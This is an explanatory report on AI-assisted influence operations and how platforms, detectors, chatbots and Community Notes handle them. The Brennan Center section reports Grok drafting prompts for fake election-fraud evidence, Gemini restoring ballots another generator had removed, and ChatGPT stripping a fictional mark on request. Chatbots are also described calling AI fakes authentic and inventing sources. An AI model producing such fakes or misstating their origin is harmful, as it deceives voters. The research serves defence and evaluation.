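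X has announced other removals in 2026. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports on a July campaign against automated replies and fake engagement. In October, X suspended 13,000 accounts that it linked to Iran, China and Russia, according to Sunil's *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations* (2026). Like TikTok's figures for removed videos, these totals include only what the platform caught.

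### Seven invented reporters

Some operations need hardly any fake accounts, because they get real publications to spread their work. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported banning a network linked to Iran that had invented seven writers and placed almost 100 articles under their names. OpenAI called the operation "Bogus Bylines", according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Persian and hid their location. They asked it to polish English articles, adapt them to each publication's requirements and draft messages to editors. ChatGPT also wrote biographies for the supposed freelancers, most of whom claimed to be American. According to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026), four of the fake names appeared on at least 21 articles in Middle East Monitor, a London outlet that almost two million people follow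 on Facebook.

A filter that looked for false claims would have struggled with these articles, because many were opinion pieces, often with nuanced arguments. One criticised an Israeli minister but also supported Israel's security. Readers couldn't know that its author didn't exist and that someone in Iran had arranged it. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Linvill, one of the researchers who measured Storm-1516, said AI had helped the operators produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled to do this a few years earlier.

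The same network also ran fake social media accounts, which did much worse than its articles. The accounts posted comments within minutes of each other, a pattern that coordination detectors check for. Most comments got only a few likes, many from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI, which rates the reach of such campaigns on a six-step scale, gave the articles a 4 and the comments a 2.

The more successful half of the operation was also harder for a social media platform to catch by checking origin and behaviour, because the deception took place in an email to an editor, before the article reached the platform. When a real outlet shares an article on its own Facebook page, the account and its followers are genuine, and if the outlet signed the article, the signature would be valid.

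OpenAI had better evidence than any platform because it could see the operators' instructions, but a company can see these only while propagandists use a model it hosts. OpenAI had closed all the accounts by August 2026, yet the latest article it found appeared in October. An editor may have had the text for months, or the operators may have switched to another tool. Companies could also share more of what they already know. Meta had come across the name "Michael Harrison", one of the seven, when it stopped an Iranian campaign in March, and a shared list of exposed names might have warned editors.

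### True origins and false claims

Critics object that verifying a file's origin proves who signed it, but not that its content is true. If someone films themselves saying that sweet wormwood tea cures malaria, the camera can still correctly sign the time, the device and every frame. Loth and colleagues report that the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, calls this a "validity gap".

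The same applies to a real photograph with a false caption. Someone can post the picture of the flooded street three years later as news of a current flood. Provenance data does help here if it has survived, because the signed date contradicts the caption. But somebody still has to compare the date with the caption, which means judging the claim.

Most false posts also don't need AI. Even on TikTok, only about a quarter of the misinformation in Science Feedback's sample contained visibly AI-made images or video. Labelling all such material correctly would therefore miss most of the false posts, and would also mark accurate posts that use AI.

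Loth and colleagues cite research showing that people generally trust a text less when its author discloses using AI, although those who know more about AI mind less. A health charity that discloses its use of an AI presenter to give correct advice could therefore lose some of its audience to someone who films himself giving false advice.

Propagandists can also use deception to bring about real events. According to NPR, Russian operatives claimed to have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish report about it, a member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching operation it had come across, and said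 the operatives had used AI to make fake material for only a minority of their work.

Supporters of the approach can accept all this and still want it, because closing a fake network limits everything it might post later, true or false, whether people or machines write the posts. But a worried customer who shares a false report that a bank has collapsed is using a real account and acting alone, so the platform has to check whether the report is true to deal with the post.

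## How well do detectors recognise machine-made falsehoods?

A platform can ask a language model to label a news report "real" or "fake" without giving the model any special training. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) tested nine models this way on MANYFAKE, a collection of 6,798 fake articles that the researchers had other models write.

### Six kinds of fake article

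The researchers started with 4,000 claims rated by Snopes, an American fact-checking site. Half were true and half false, and they left out claims with vague ratings such as "mixture". They then gave a language model, usually GPT-5 mini, six kinds of instruction, based on what people had done in an earlier experiment that rewarded them for writing fake news with AI. In the simplest kind, the model received only a topic and invented the rest. In others, it received a true claim and changed a detail, or attached the claim to the circumstances of a different story. To make these mismatches plausible, a program chose the most similar circumstances from another claim in the collection.

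A second, smaller model polished each article by adding invented authorities, background or true facts, or by making the style more journalistic. It revised about half the articles in one to three rounds. For the rest, it wrote three versions and kept the one it rated most convincing. A program then deleted leftover notes and disclaimers. One article falsely reports that the Three Stooges, a comedy trio, performed at half-time in the first Super Bowl, but gives the game's correct date and stadium.

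Two researchers checked 480 articles before the polishing and flagged 49. Some of these contained a refusal by the writing model, a statement that the story was fictional, or a correction of the falsehood the model was supposed to repeat. The team removed articles like these from the whole collection, and 96% of the checked sample then passed.

The table shows how often three of the tested models labelled each kind of article fake. It covers the articles revised in rounds, 565 of each kind. GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 answered straight away, while Gemini 3 Flash reasoned before answering.

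| Instruction to the writing model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a story on a topic (direct prompting) | 10% | 73% | 92% |
| Build a story around a false claim | 29% | 87% | 95% |
| Write a false story in the style of a real article | 12% | 62% | 75% |
| Invent new circumstances for a true claim | 2% | 60% | 78% |
| Attach a true claim to the wrong circumstances | 2% | 50% | 66% |
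| Change small details of a true claim | 2% | 48% | 66% |

This version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024 and GPT-5.1 from November 2025, so in a year OpenAI's models went from catching a tenth of the directly prompted stories to almost three quarters. Conclusions from 2024 tests about how well language models detect fake news are badly out of date. But even Gemini missed a third of the articles that changed small details of a true claim. Wang and colleagues think such mixtures of truth and falsehood are closer to real-world fake news, and that earlier detectors may have scored well because researchers tested them mainly on entirely false stories.

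Letting a model reason before it answers doesn't reliably help. Gemini improved on all six kinds of article, for example from 55% to 66% on small distortions. GPT-5.1 gained slightly on three kinds and lost on the other three, for example falling from 73% to 67% on direct prompting.

Articles polished with invented authorities or extra background were easier to catch than those polished with additional true facts or a more journalistic style. Wang and colleagues suggest that a made-up expert gives the detector another falsehood to find. When Gemini gave the right verdict, its explanation usually cited factual inconsistencies or wrong names. The two best models did well on stories about AI and technology but poorly on stories about COVID-19 and public health, and GPT-5.1 was also weak on local news.

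One likely reason for these differences is that the models couldn't search the web, so they could only compare each article with what they had learned in training. Their training data probably included a lot about technology companies and little about town councils. It probably also included many of the Snopes articles debunking the false claims that some stories were built around, which may be why those stories were the easiest to catch. Training would help much less with a false report about something that supposedly happened last night, so the scores may be too high for breaking news. They may also be too low for a filter that can look things up.

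### False alarms on real news

Since every MANYFAKE article is fake, the percentages in the table measure only recall. A program that answered "fake" every time would score 100%. A coin toss would score about 50%, far above GPT-4o's 2% on distorted facts, so GPT-4o was evidently labelling almost everything real. The newer models may be better at telling fake from real, or they may just label more articles fake whether or not they are, as a classifier does when its threshold is lowered. Only a test that includes real articles can show which explanation is right.

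Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, tested four recent models on 1,421 real entertainment stories and 379 real hard-news stories, all from a collection of celebrity news. GPT-5.2 wrongly called 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard-news stories fake. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the same with 17.5% and 7.4%, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely made the mistake with either kind.

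False positive rates like GPT-5.2's would be a serious problem for a platform. If 100 of 1,000 articles were fake, a detector that caught 73% of them and wrongly flagged 12.1% of the others would flag 73 fake articles and 109 real ones. Only 40% of the flagged articles would be fake, or about 31% if the fakes were small distortions and the detector caught only 48% of them. This estimate is rough because it combines GPT-5.1's recall on one collection with GPT-5.2's false positive rate on another.

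The result for Gemini 3 Flash is more encouraging, because it caught most of the fakes in MANYFAKE and rarely labelled the real stories fake, so it can't just be calling everything fake. But the real stories come from a collection published in 2020, and the models may have memorised some of them in training. They might be worse at telling true reports from invented ones when the events happened after their training ended.

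Lai also looked for the cause of the false alarms. In 29 of 85 cases, the model had mainly treated claims about someone's private life as impossible to verify. In another 21, it had mainly treated entertainment journalism itself as unreliable, and in 6 it had done both. Style doesn't seem to explain much. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten as hard news, GPT-5.2's false alarm rate rose from 22% to 32%.

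Changing the instructions sometimes helped. Telling DeepSeek that it was an entertainment fact-checker corrected 77 of 155 false alarms without reducing recall, although it still caught only about half the fake stories. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek was also inconsistent. When Lai resubmitted the 249 real stories it had wrongly called fake, using the original instruction and a setting meant to keep its answers stable, it changed its verdict on 94. A publisher might therefore get a different result by resubmitting an article that a filter had demoted.

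### Cancer claims on Reddit

The gap between older and newer models can also disappear with other kinds of falsehood. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested language models on Reddit posts about cancer that human reviewers had labelled. GPT-5.5, a later model than any in MANYFAKE, had an F1 of 0.885, while GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash both had 0.888. GPT-4o caught 97% of the misinformation and GPT-5.5 only 91%, so GPT-5.5 must have raised fewer false alarms to reach a similar F1.

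GPT-4o was therefore very good at this task but nearly useless on the distorted news in MANYFAKE. False claims about cancer often contradict medical facts that a model would have seen many times in training, and so does the claim that sweet wormwood tea cures malaria. A model is less likely to have seen the exact date of a local event. The two tests also used different instructions, and the wording of a question can affect a model's answer.

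The researchers then ran two of the models on about 134,000 posts. GPT-4o flagged 2,933 of them, or 2.2%, and Gemini flagged 3,680. If GPT-4o wrongly flagged 1% of the acceptable posts, about 1,300 of its 2,933 flags would be mistakes. To reduce such mistakes, the researchers counted only the posts that both models had flagged. This improves precision as long as the models don't make the same mistakes, but it lowers recall.

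### Style as a shortcut

Before language models could detect fake news, most detectors were classifiers that learned from labelled examples, and much of what they learned was style. Wang and colleagues cite several papers, including one from 2024 by Canyu Chen and Kai Shu, which found that machine-written fake news can be substantially harder to detect than fake news written by people, especially when a model rewrites an existing story. Lai summarises another study, in which Wu, Guo and Hooi used a language model to rewrite fake news in the style of reputable outlets. The best detectors' F1 scores fell by up to 38%.

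A 2023 study by Su and colleagues appears to have found the opposite. According to Lai, their detectors flagged fake news more readily when a machine had written it, and also labelled real news as fake after a language model had paraphrased it.

These findings are compatible if the detectors were using style as a substitute for truth. A detector that has learned to associate fake news with sloppy, emotional writing will miss a fake that a language model has rewritten to look respectable. One that associates fake news with the smooth style of a language model will flag that fake, but it will also flag any accurate report that a journalist has tidied up with a chatbot.

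Flagging accurate articles as false because they contain AI-written text is becoming more harmful as journalists use AI more. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used Pangram, a commercial detector, to look for AI-written text in the American press. A filter that treated signs of AI as signs of falsehood would penalise many ordinary newspapers.

### Detectors of AI-written text

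Tools such as Pangram and GPTZero estimate only whether a machine wrote a text, as Grover's detector did. Their makers publish error rates, and several research groups have tested the tools independently, usually because they needed a detector for a study of something else.

Detectors do much better in practice than the theorem about machine-written text might suggest. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested both tools on 200 texts by people and 200 by recent language models, including news articles and Reddit posts, and neither tool made a mistake. But the sample is small, and a detector with a true false positive rate of 1.5% would still classify all 200 human texts correctly about one time in 20. The human texts also came from a public collection for testing detectors, so the companies may have seen them before.

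*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) avoids some of these problems by using essays that applicants submitted before the release of ChatGPT, which people almost certainly wrote themselves. Pangram and GPTZero labelled very few of them "AI". But both tools can also label a text "mixed", and GPTZero provides a confidence level. When the researchers also counted mixed labels and low-confidence verdicts, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold. Pangram's rate also rose sharply when they included mixed labels.

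This matters if most propaganda operations have a person review the drafts, as Musser expected. When that person rewrites some sentences, the result is a mixed text. A platform that acts only on the "AI" label will wrongly flag few people but may miss edited propaganda. If it also acts on "mixed", it will wrongly flag many more.

Accuracy also varies between detectors. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared the accuracy of seven detectors at a fixed threshold. Pangram scored 0.982 out of 1 and GPTZero 0.909. Another commercial tool, Originality.ai, scored 0.897, level with the best free detector. It was good at catching AI text but was also more likely to flag human text.

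Even good detectors give conflicting results on real newspaper articles. The study of the American press ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-written and 500 it had labelled human, counting "mixed" as AI.

| | GPTZero: human | GPTZero: AI or mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram: human | 490 | 10 |
| Pangram: AI | 108 | 392 |

Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote these articles. GPTZero did not flag 22% of the articles that Pangram labelled AI-written, so either GPTZero missed them or Pangram mislabelled them. The admissions essays make the first explanation more likely, because Pangram rarely labelled human-written essays as AI. Still, a newspaper accused of using AI could reasonably ask why another tool had cleared it.

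### Short posts from retrained models

Most of these tests used essays and articles, which give a detector plenty of text to analyse. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, focused on tweets. They were interested in campaigns that fake public support for a cause, where individual posts needn't be false.

The researchers collected 11,000 tweets by people on 11 controversial topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all from before March 2022. They had four language models from OpenAI and Meta write tweets on the same topics. In one method, GPT-4o summarised the topic and opinion of a real tweet, and a model wrote a new tweet from the summary. The researchers also retrained versions of each model on either 800 or 2,000 real tweets about other subjects. The retraining took between ten minutes and three hours and cost at most $26. In all, the models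 produced more than 500,000 posts.

A detector trained on a standard model's output recognised that model's tweets with up to 99% accuracy. Accuracy dropped significantly for retrained models, even when the detector had trained on their output too. It dropped further when the detector had no access to the model, for example because a propagandist kept it private. Training on examples from closely related retrained models didn't solve the problem.

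The standard models' tweets were recognisable partly because they were longer than people's and had more hashtags and far more emojis. On a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means that every machine-written tweet has more emojis than every human one, GPT-4o's tweets scored 0.92 before retraining and 0.05 afterwards. The difference in length almost disappeared as well. A detector that is 99% accurate on standard models may owe much of that accuracy to differences that $26 of retraining can remove.

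People couldn't make up for the detectors' failures. When 250 participants judged tweets, they were right about those from the retrained GPT-4o only 54% of the time. Newer commercial detectors may do better than the ones Dawkins and colleagues tested, but a perfect score on ordinary chatbot text doesn't show that, because a propagandist with a modest budget can use a retrained model instead.

### Election fakes and the chatbots that made them

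People are no better with recent AI images than with those tweets. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54%. Many people now ask a chatbot instead of judging for themselves.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how well that works between February and August 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, explained its method in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers first asked chatbots to draft 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but Grok wrote them. With these prompts, every generator they tried produced deceptive material, much of it convincing.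 Ahmed mentions a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters and an invented raid on a voter registration drive.

Some of the generators' safeguards were easy to get around. The video and image company Runway made a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back. One version of ChatGPT would produce a fake memo only with a mark showing it was fictional, but a faster version removed the mark on request.

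The researchers then asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic. Norden called the chatbots "uniformly bad" at this. Some classified images they had generated as authentic, linked them to real events or credited them to real photographers. Most also failed to identify fake audio and video.

The same study found that chatbots were much better with text. Six of them disputed every election conspiracy theory they were given, even when the researchers kept pressing. Half of all responses contained an error or a bad citation, but they got the main point right. So a chatbot may correctly deny that people are stuffing ballot boxes, then accept a fake photograph of someone doing it. Norden also noted that election conspiracy theories tend to repeat old themes, which gives chatbots the same kind of advantage they may have had with the Snopes claims in MANYFAKE.

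In October 2026 the Brennan Center tried its image prompts again on six generators. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, report real safety improvements only at OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now responded with cartoons. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled.

### Videos without their watermark

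Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, measured how often chatbots fail to recognise AI-generated video. Working for NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims online, they used OpenAI's generator Sora to make 20 videos based on false claims that had already spread. Sora adds a visible moving logo to its videos, and they used a free tool to remove it from a copy of each one. They then asked three chatbots whether each video was real and, separately, whether it was AI-generated. Each chatbot took 40 tests on the videos with the logo and 40 on the copies without it.

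| Chatbot | Failed with the logo | Failed without the logo |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 30% | 95% |
| ChatGPT | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| Gemini | 0% | 78% |

The chatbots apparently relied more on the logo than on the footage. They sometimes misidentified even marked videos, and Grok attributed one to "Sora News", a non-existent broadcaster. Chomnalez and Marchl counted a refusal to answer as a failure, which is a little harsh, since a tool that can't recognise AI video should disclose that. But the chatbots seldom did. OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT lacks this ability, yet ChatGPT's answers mentioned the limitation in only 2.5% of the tests. Like MANYFAKE, the test included no genuine material, so it can't show how often a chatbot would call real footage fake.

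Gemini's better results also seem to depend on watermarks and provenance data. It recognised all five images from Google's own generator after the visible watermark was removed, which Google attributes to its invisible watermark. Norden said that after California's labelling law took effect in August, Gemini was the only chatbot in the Brennan Center's tests that read the provenance data in an image. It also became more careful, describing what the data showed and advising users to look for other evidence. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, Ahmed (2026) found in October that most chatbots still weren't looking for such data.

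All but one of the company detectors that Indicator and WITNESS tried missed some images made with their own company's generator, although specialised tools should do better than general chatbots. These images should be the easiest to recognise, because the company controls both the generator and the mark. A fake that has already circulated is likely to be harder, since people may have cropped it, filmed it off a screen or added a caption, and no one knows in advance which company's detector to try.

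Chatbots also make mistakes about fakes that are already spreading. Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about false claims and fake content online, including AI-generated images. Multiple models replied with misinformation, both before and after Full Fact published articles about the same material.

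## Can claims be checked as fast as posts appear?

The wording of a sentence can't show whether it is true, because that depends on what happened in the world. Software that looks for signs of editing may detect a swapped face in a photograph, but as Amarasinghe, Singh and Singh explain in *D-SECURE* (2026), it can't tell whether an unedited photograph is being used to support a false story. Checking a new claim therefore requires evidence from outside the post, and people keep reading the post while someone looks for that evidence.

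### Checking one post step by step

In an invented example, a post from the week before an election shows torn envelopes in a bin and reads, "Disgusting. Officials in Millbrook dumped 3,000 mail ballots behind the library last night. Why is nobody talking about this?"

An automated fact-checker first picks out the claims to check. The insult and the question can't be true or false, so the program drops them and keeps the claims that officials dumped 3,000 ballots behind the library and that the photograph shows them. It also has to work out which Millbrook the post refers to and what date "last night" was. Mistakes here affect every later step. For example, if the program shortens the first claim to "officials dumped mail ballots", a true report from another county will seem to confirm it.

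The next step is claim matching. The program converts the claim into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for sentences with similar meanings. It has already done this for every fact-check in its database, so it only has to compare lists. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their sizes, where a list's size is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the similarity is 0.96. Lists that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but a computer can still compare thousands of them almost instantly.

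Looking up a claim in a database of fact-checks works well when the right fact-check exists. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, built a database of 24,451 summaries of articles from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site. When they searched it for a claim, the right summary was among the six most similar 98% of the time, and it usually came first. Their test was easier than a platform's task because they searched with PolitiFact's own wording of each claim, and every claim had a matching article.

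For the Millbrook post, the closest match might be an old fact-check of discarded envelopes in another state. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (2026), Renée DiResta, who has studied several American elections, lists destroyed ballots among the plots that recur in every election with a new location. The similarity score would be high, but the old article can't show what happened in Millbrook, so a second program, often a language model, has to decide whether the two texts make the same claim. If it matches claims too loosely, the platform will label accurate posts as false, but if it is too strict, people can avoid a label by changing a few words.

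Without a match, the program has to find evidence itself. It can search for county statements and local press reports, and run a reverse image search to see whether the photograph appeared online before. Amarasinghe and colleagues use a program that can also estimate where a picture was taken. But DiResta, who built an AI system to draft corrections for X, found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Officials may also answer a rumour on Facebook, where her program may not be able to read the answer. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to publish the same information elsewhere.

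Finally, the program compares the claim with the evidence and reaches a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. If the county explains that the envelopes were empty ones from an earlier election, the evidence refutes the claim. If nobody has explained them yet, the verdict should be "not enough information". The program shouldn't treat a lack of news reports as a refutation, because rumours sometimes turn out to be true, as DiResta points out.

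Amarasinghe and colleagues add a check for edited images and text after this step. If the evidence is insufficient but the photograph shows signs of editing, their system can return "manipulated but unverifiable". That verdict gives a platform a reason for caution even though the claim has not been shown to be true or false.

### How accurate are language models with search?

DeVerna and colleagues tested 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or abstain. Standard models relying on their training alone had an F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, averaged across the ratings. Letting models reason first did not consistently help. The scores that improved rose by only 0.06 on average, and one of Google's models did slightly worse. Web search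 raised GPT-4o's F1 by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited any source.

When the researchers gave the models the six or so most similar summaries from their database, scores rose much further, to a high of 0.90 for GPT-4o. But each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, so the models mostly had to recognise the right summary and copy its rating, which takes less judgement than assessing a claim from scratch. Copying probably also explains much of the gain from web search, since GPT-4o linked to the original PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. The study therefore provides good evidence that a language model can apply an existing fact-check, but little evidence about how it would handle claims that nobody has checked. DeVerna and colleagues warn that results on breaking news may be worse.

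Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones seem to do better. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots, all with web access, about 15 falsehoods that Russia, China, Iran or their supporters had spread since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. An answer counted as a debunking only if it began by correcting the claim, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. All six chatbots corrected the false premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

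Some of the other answers were partly right. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Chatbots were still less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to leave a falsehood unchallenged, but the AI summaries that some search engines put above their results were more likely to. Google objected that the questions were unusual and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

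Like MANYFAKE, that test contained only falsehoods, but people often ask for checks on claims that are true. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which X users asked Grok, the platform's chatbot, to verify a post. Grok judged 19,042 original posts to be either true or false, and called 51.4% of them true.

To check that Grok wasn't simply confirming or denying whatever users asked about, the researchers put 600 of the cases to Perplexity, a rival AI search tool. Where Perplexity reached a verdict, it matched 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. So Grok's verdicts depended on the post, but both systems may have used the same mistaken sources. Users also had little information for checking Grok's answers themselves, because only 30% named a source or gave a link. Most of the others referred vaguely to reports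 or searches.

Comparisons with people are harder to interpret because professional fact-checkers often disagree. Wack and Warren cite a study by Renault and colleagues in which three professionals rated 188 posts that users had asked about. An earlier version of Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time.

Grok's accuracy could be higher than its 57.9% agreement with a fact-checker, because fact-checkers make mistakes too. If every post were simply true or false and everyone's mistakes were independent, two people who are each right with probability *q* would agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)². Agreement of 59.3% would then make each fact-checker right about 72% of the time, and Grok about 68%. These assumptions are too simple, since many posts mix truth and falsehood. But the calculation shows that disagreement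 with one fact-checker is weak evidence of an error, and that even a perfect program would often seem wrong on posts like these.

### How Community Notes chooses notes

Grok answers within seconds, but its answers appear under the question and often reach only small audiences, according to research cited by Wack and Warren. A Community Note appears under the post itself, but X displays it only after other users have rated it, and a simple majority of favorable ratings isn't enough.

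A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's program then fits a formula to all the ratings, which in simplified form is

rating ≈ average + *g* + *h* + *v* × *s*

where *g* is how generous the rater usually is, *h* is how helpful the note is, *v* is the rater's viewpoint and *s* is the note's slant. Nobody tells the program who is on the left or right. It looks for the values that best reproduce the ratings, so people who tend to rate alike end up with similar viewpoints. In practice these line up closely with political ideology, according to Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the slant accounts for the difference. The note appears if *h* is high enough.

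For example, suppose 90 left-leaning and 10 right-leaning users rate two notes. In each group, 70% find the first note helpful. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right finds the second helpful. In a majority vote, the second note would win by 90% to 70%. But the formula treats its appeal to one side as slant and scores its helpfulness at 50%, halfway between the two groups, so the first note ranks higher.

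X's program also pulls *h* towards zero, and a note needs enough ratings to outweigh the pull. This protects users from a bad note that a few friends have approved, but it keeps good notes hidden while they wait for ratings.

The protection has some value. Columbia Journalism Review describes a draft note that wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a crowd in Boston was from 2017. The note never won approval, but screenshots of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz based a post on it that he later deleted. If X showed notes sooner, more mistakes like this would appear under posts.

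### How many false posts get a note

Notes that do appear seem fairly reliable. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines accurate. But it also cites research showing that X never displays a note on 91% of posts that have at least one proposed.

Once someone has proposed a Community Note, posts that users ask Grok about are somewhat more likely than other posts to have one displayed, perhaps because more people see them. Of the 29,294 such posts that Wack and Warren examined, 4,565 had a proposed note and 968 had one on display. That is 21% of the posts with a proposed note, but only 3.3% of the total. In a separate sample of 69,157 posts that users had asked Grok about, *Asking Grok* (2026) also found little overlap with Community Notes and concluded that demand for fact-checking exceeded supply.

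Part of that gap comes from X's rules. Users may write notes defending accurate posts, and they wrote 2,981 of them on the posts in Wack and Warren's study, but X doesn't display these notes. A person who doubts a true post can therefore get an answer from Grok but won't see a note confirming the post.

False posts about elections often go without notes too. In October 2026, NewsGuard reviewed posts on X that spread false claims about the American midterm elections and found that 93.1% had no note. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), only 13 posts had one, which implies a sample of about 188 posts. Elon Musk, who owns X, promoted at least four of the false claims, and none of those posts had a note.

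NewsGuard described its figure as a share of false claims, but the arithmetic fits a share of posts. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026), none of the sampled posts for 23 of the 27 claims had a note. Counting by claim therefore gives a slightly different share, 85%. All 13 posts with notes must have concerned the other four claims.

In the terms used for filters, notes had a recall of 6.9% in this sample. Their recall across X may be higher, because NewsGuard checked only election claims, where agreement between the two sides is especially hard to reach. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, found the same weakness in 2024. Accurate notes weren't displayed on 209 of the 283 misleading election posts it studied (74%), Fortune (2024) reported. CCDH (2024) blamed the need for consensus. The two groups chose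 their samples differently, so the figures don't show that X's coverage has got worse.

Even with enough volunteers, disagreement can block a correction, because a side strongly attached to a false claim can in effect veto it. During the Los Angeles mayoral election, a post with 4.6 million views claimed that the challenger Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 votes. The claim came from a screenshot of the Associated Press website, which was still updating its count. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that people and AI programs proposed more than 50 notes, but none won approval despite plenty of ratings.

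Meta's Community Notes program, which replaced professional fact-checking in the United States, is still small. For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. Meta put the average at 240 notes a day. About a quarter were political, and some corrected politicians, whose posts Meta's professional fact-checkers weren't allowed to rate. But many of the notes gave opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact.

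### Notes written by AI

Since July 2025, X has let outside developers run programs that write notes, though people still rate the notes. Li and Bakker built a program that searches the web and X, checks whether there is enough evidence and drafts a note. Between November 2025 and January 2026 it wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, which the researchers compared with 1,332 notes people wrote on the same posts.

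X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. But X gave AI programs access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so when a post had both kinds of note, people had usually written theirs first. The typical human note therefore collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22. Because *h* stays low until a note has enough ratings, a later note can go undisplayed even if it is better.

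Individual ratings favoured the AI notes. Among politically neutral raters, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than human ones. The advantage was smaller among people with strong views, especially on the right. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18. Raters thought the AI notes used more neutral language and better sources. However, these ratings measure how helpful people found the notes, and a well-written note can still be wrong.

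The AI did best on posts about health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find and many fact-checks already exist. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, which involve the fakes that worry people most about AI.

Drafting notes faster can't remove the need for consensus. DiResta's program uses several models to draft and check corrections of election rumours, and she approves each one before submitting it to Community Notes. She found that even an accurate, neutral note may never appear. She also reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that produce most of the AI notes that users rate.

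### How many views come before the check

*Needs More Ratings* cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement. The table shows what a shorter delay could achieve for a hypothetical false post that will eventually get 1 million views and gets half of its remaining views every six hours. After *t* hours, the share of its eventual views that the post has received is 1 − 2^(−*t*/6). The table also shows a faster post, which gets half of its remaining views every two hours.

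| Check appears after | Views already gone, slower post | Views already gone, faster post |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 1 hour | 11% | 29% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 88% |
| 14 hours | 80% | 99% |
| 24 hours | 94% | almost 100% |

For the slower post, a check after 14 hours comes before the last 200,000 views. Cutting the delay to seven hours would raise that number to about 445,000. For the faster post, the same cut would raise it only from about 8,000 to 88,000. A platform that wants to correct fast-moving posts therefore has to act within an hour or two, or limit their reach until they are checked.

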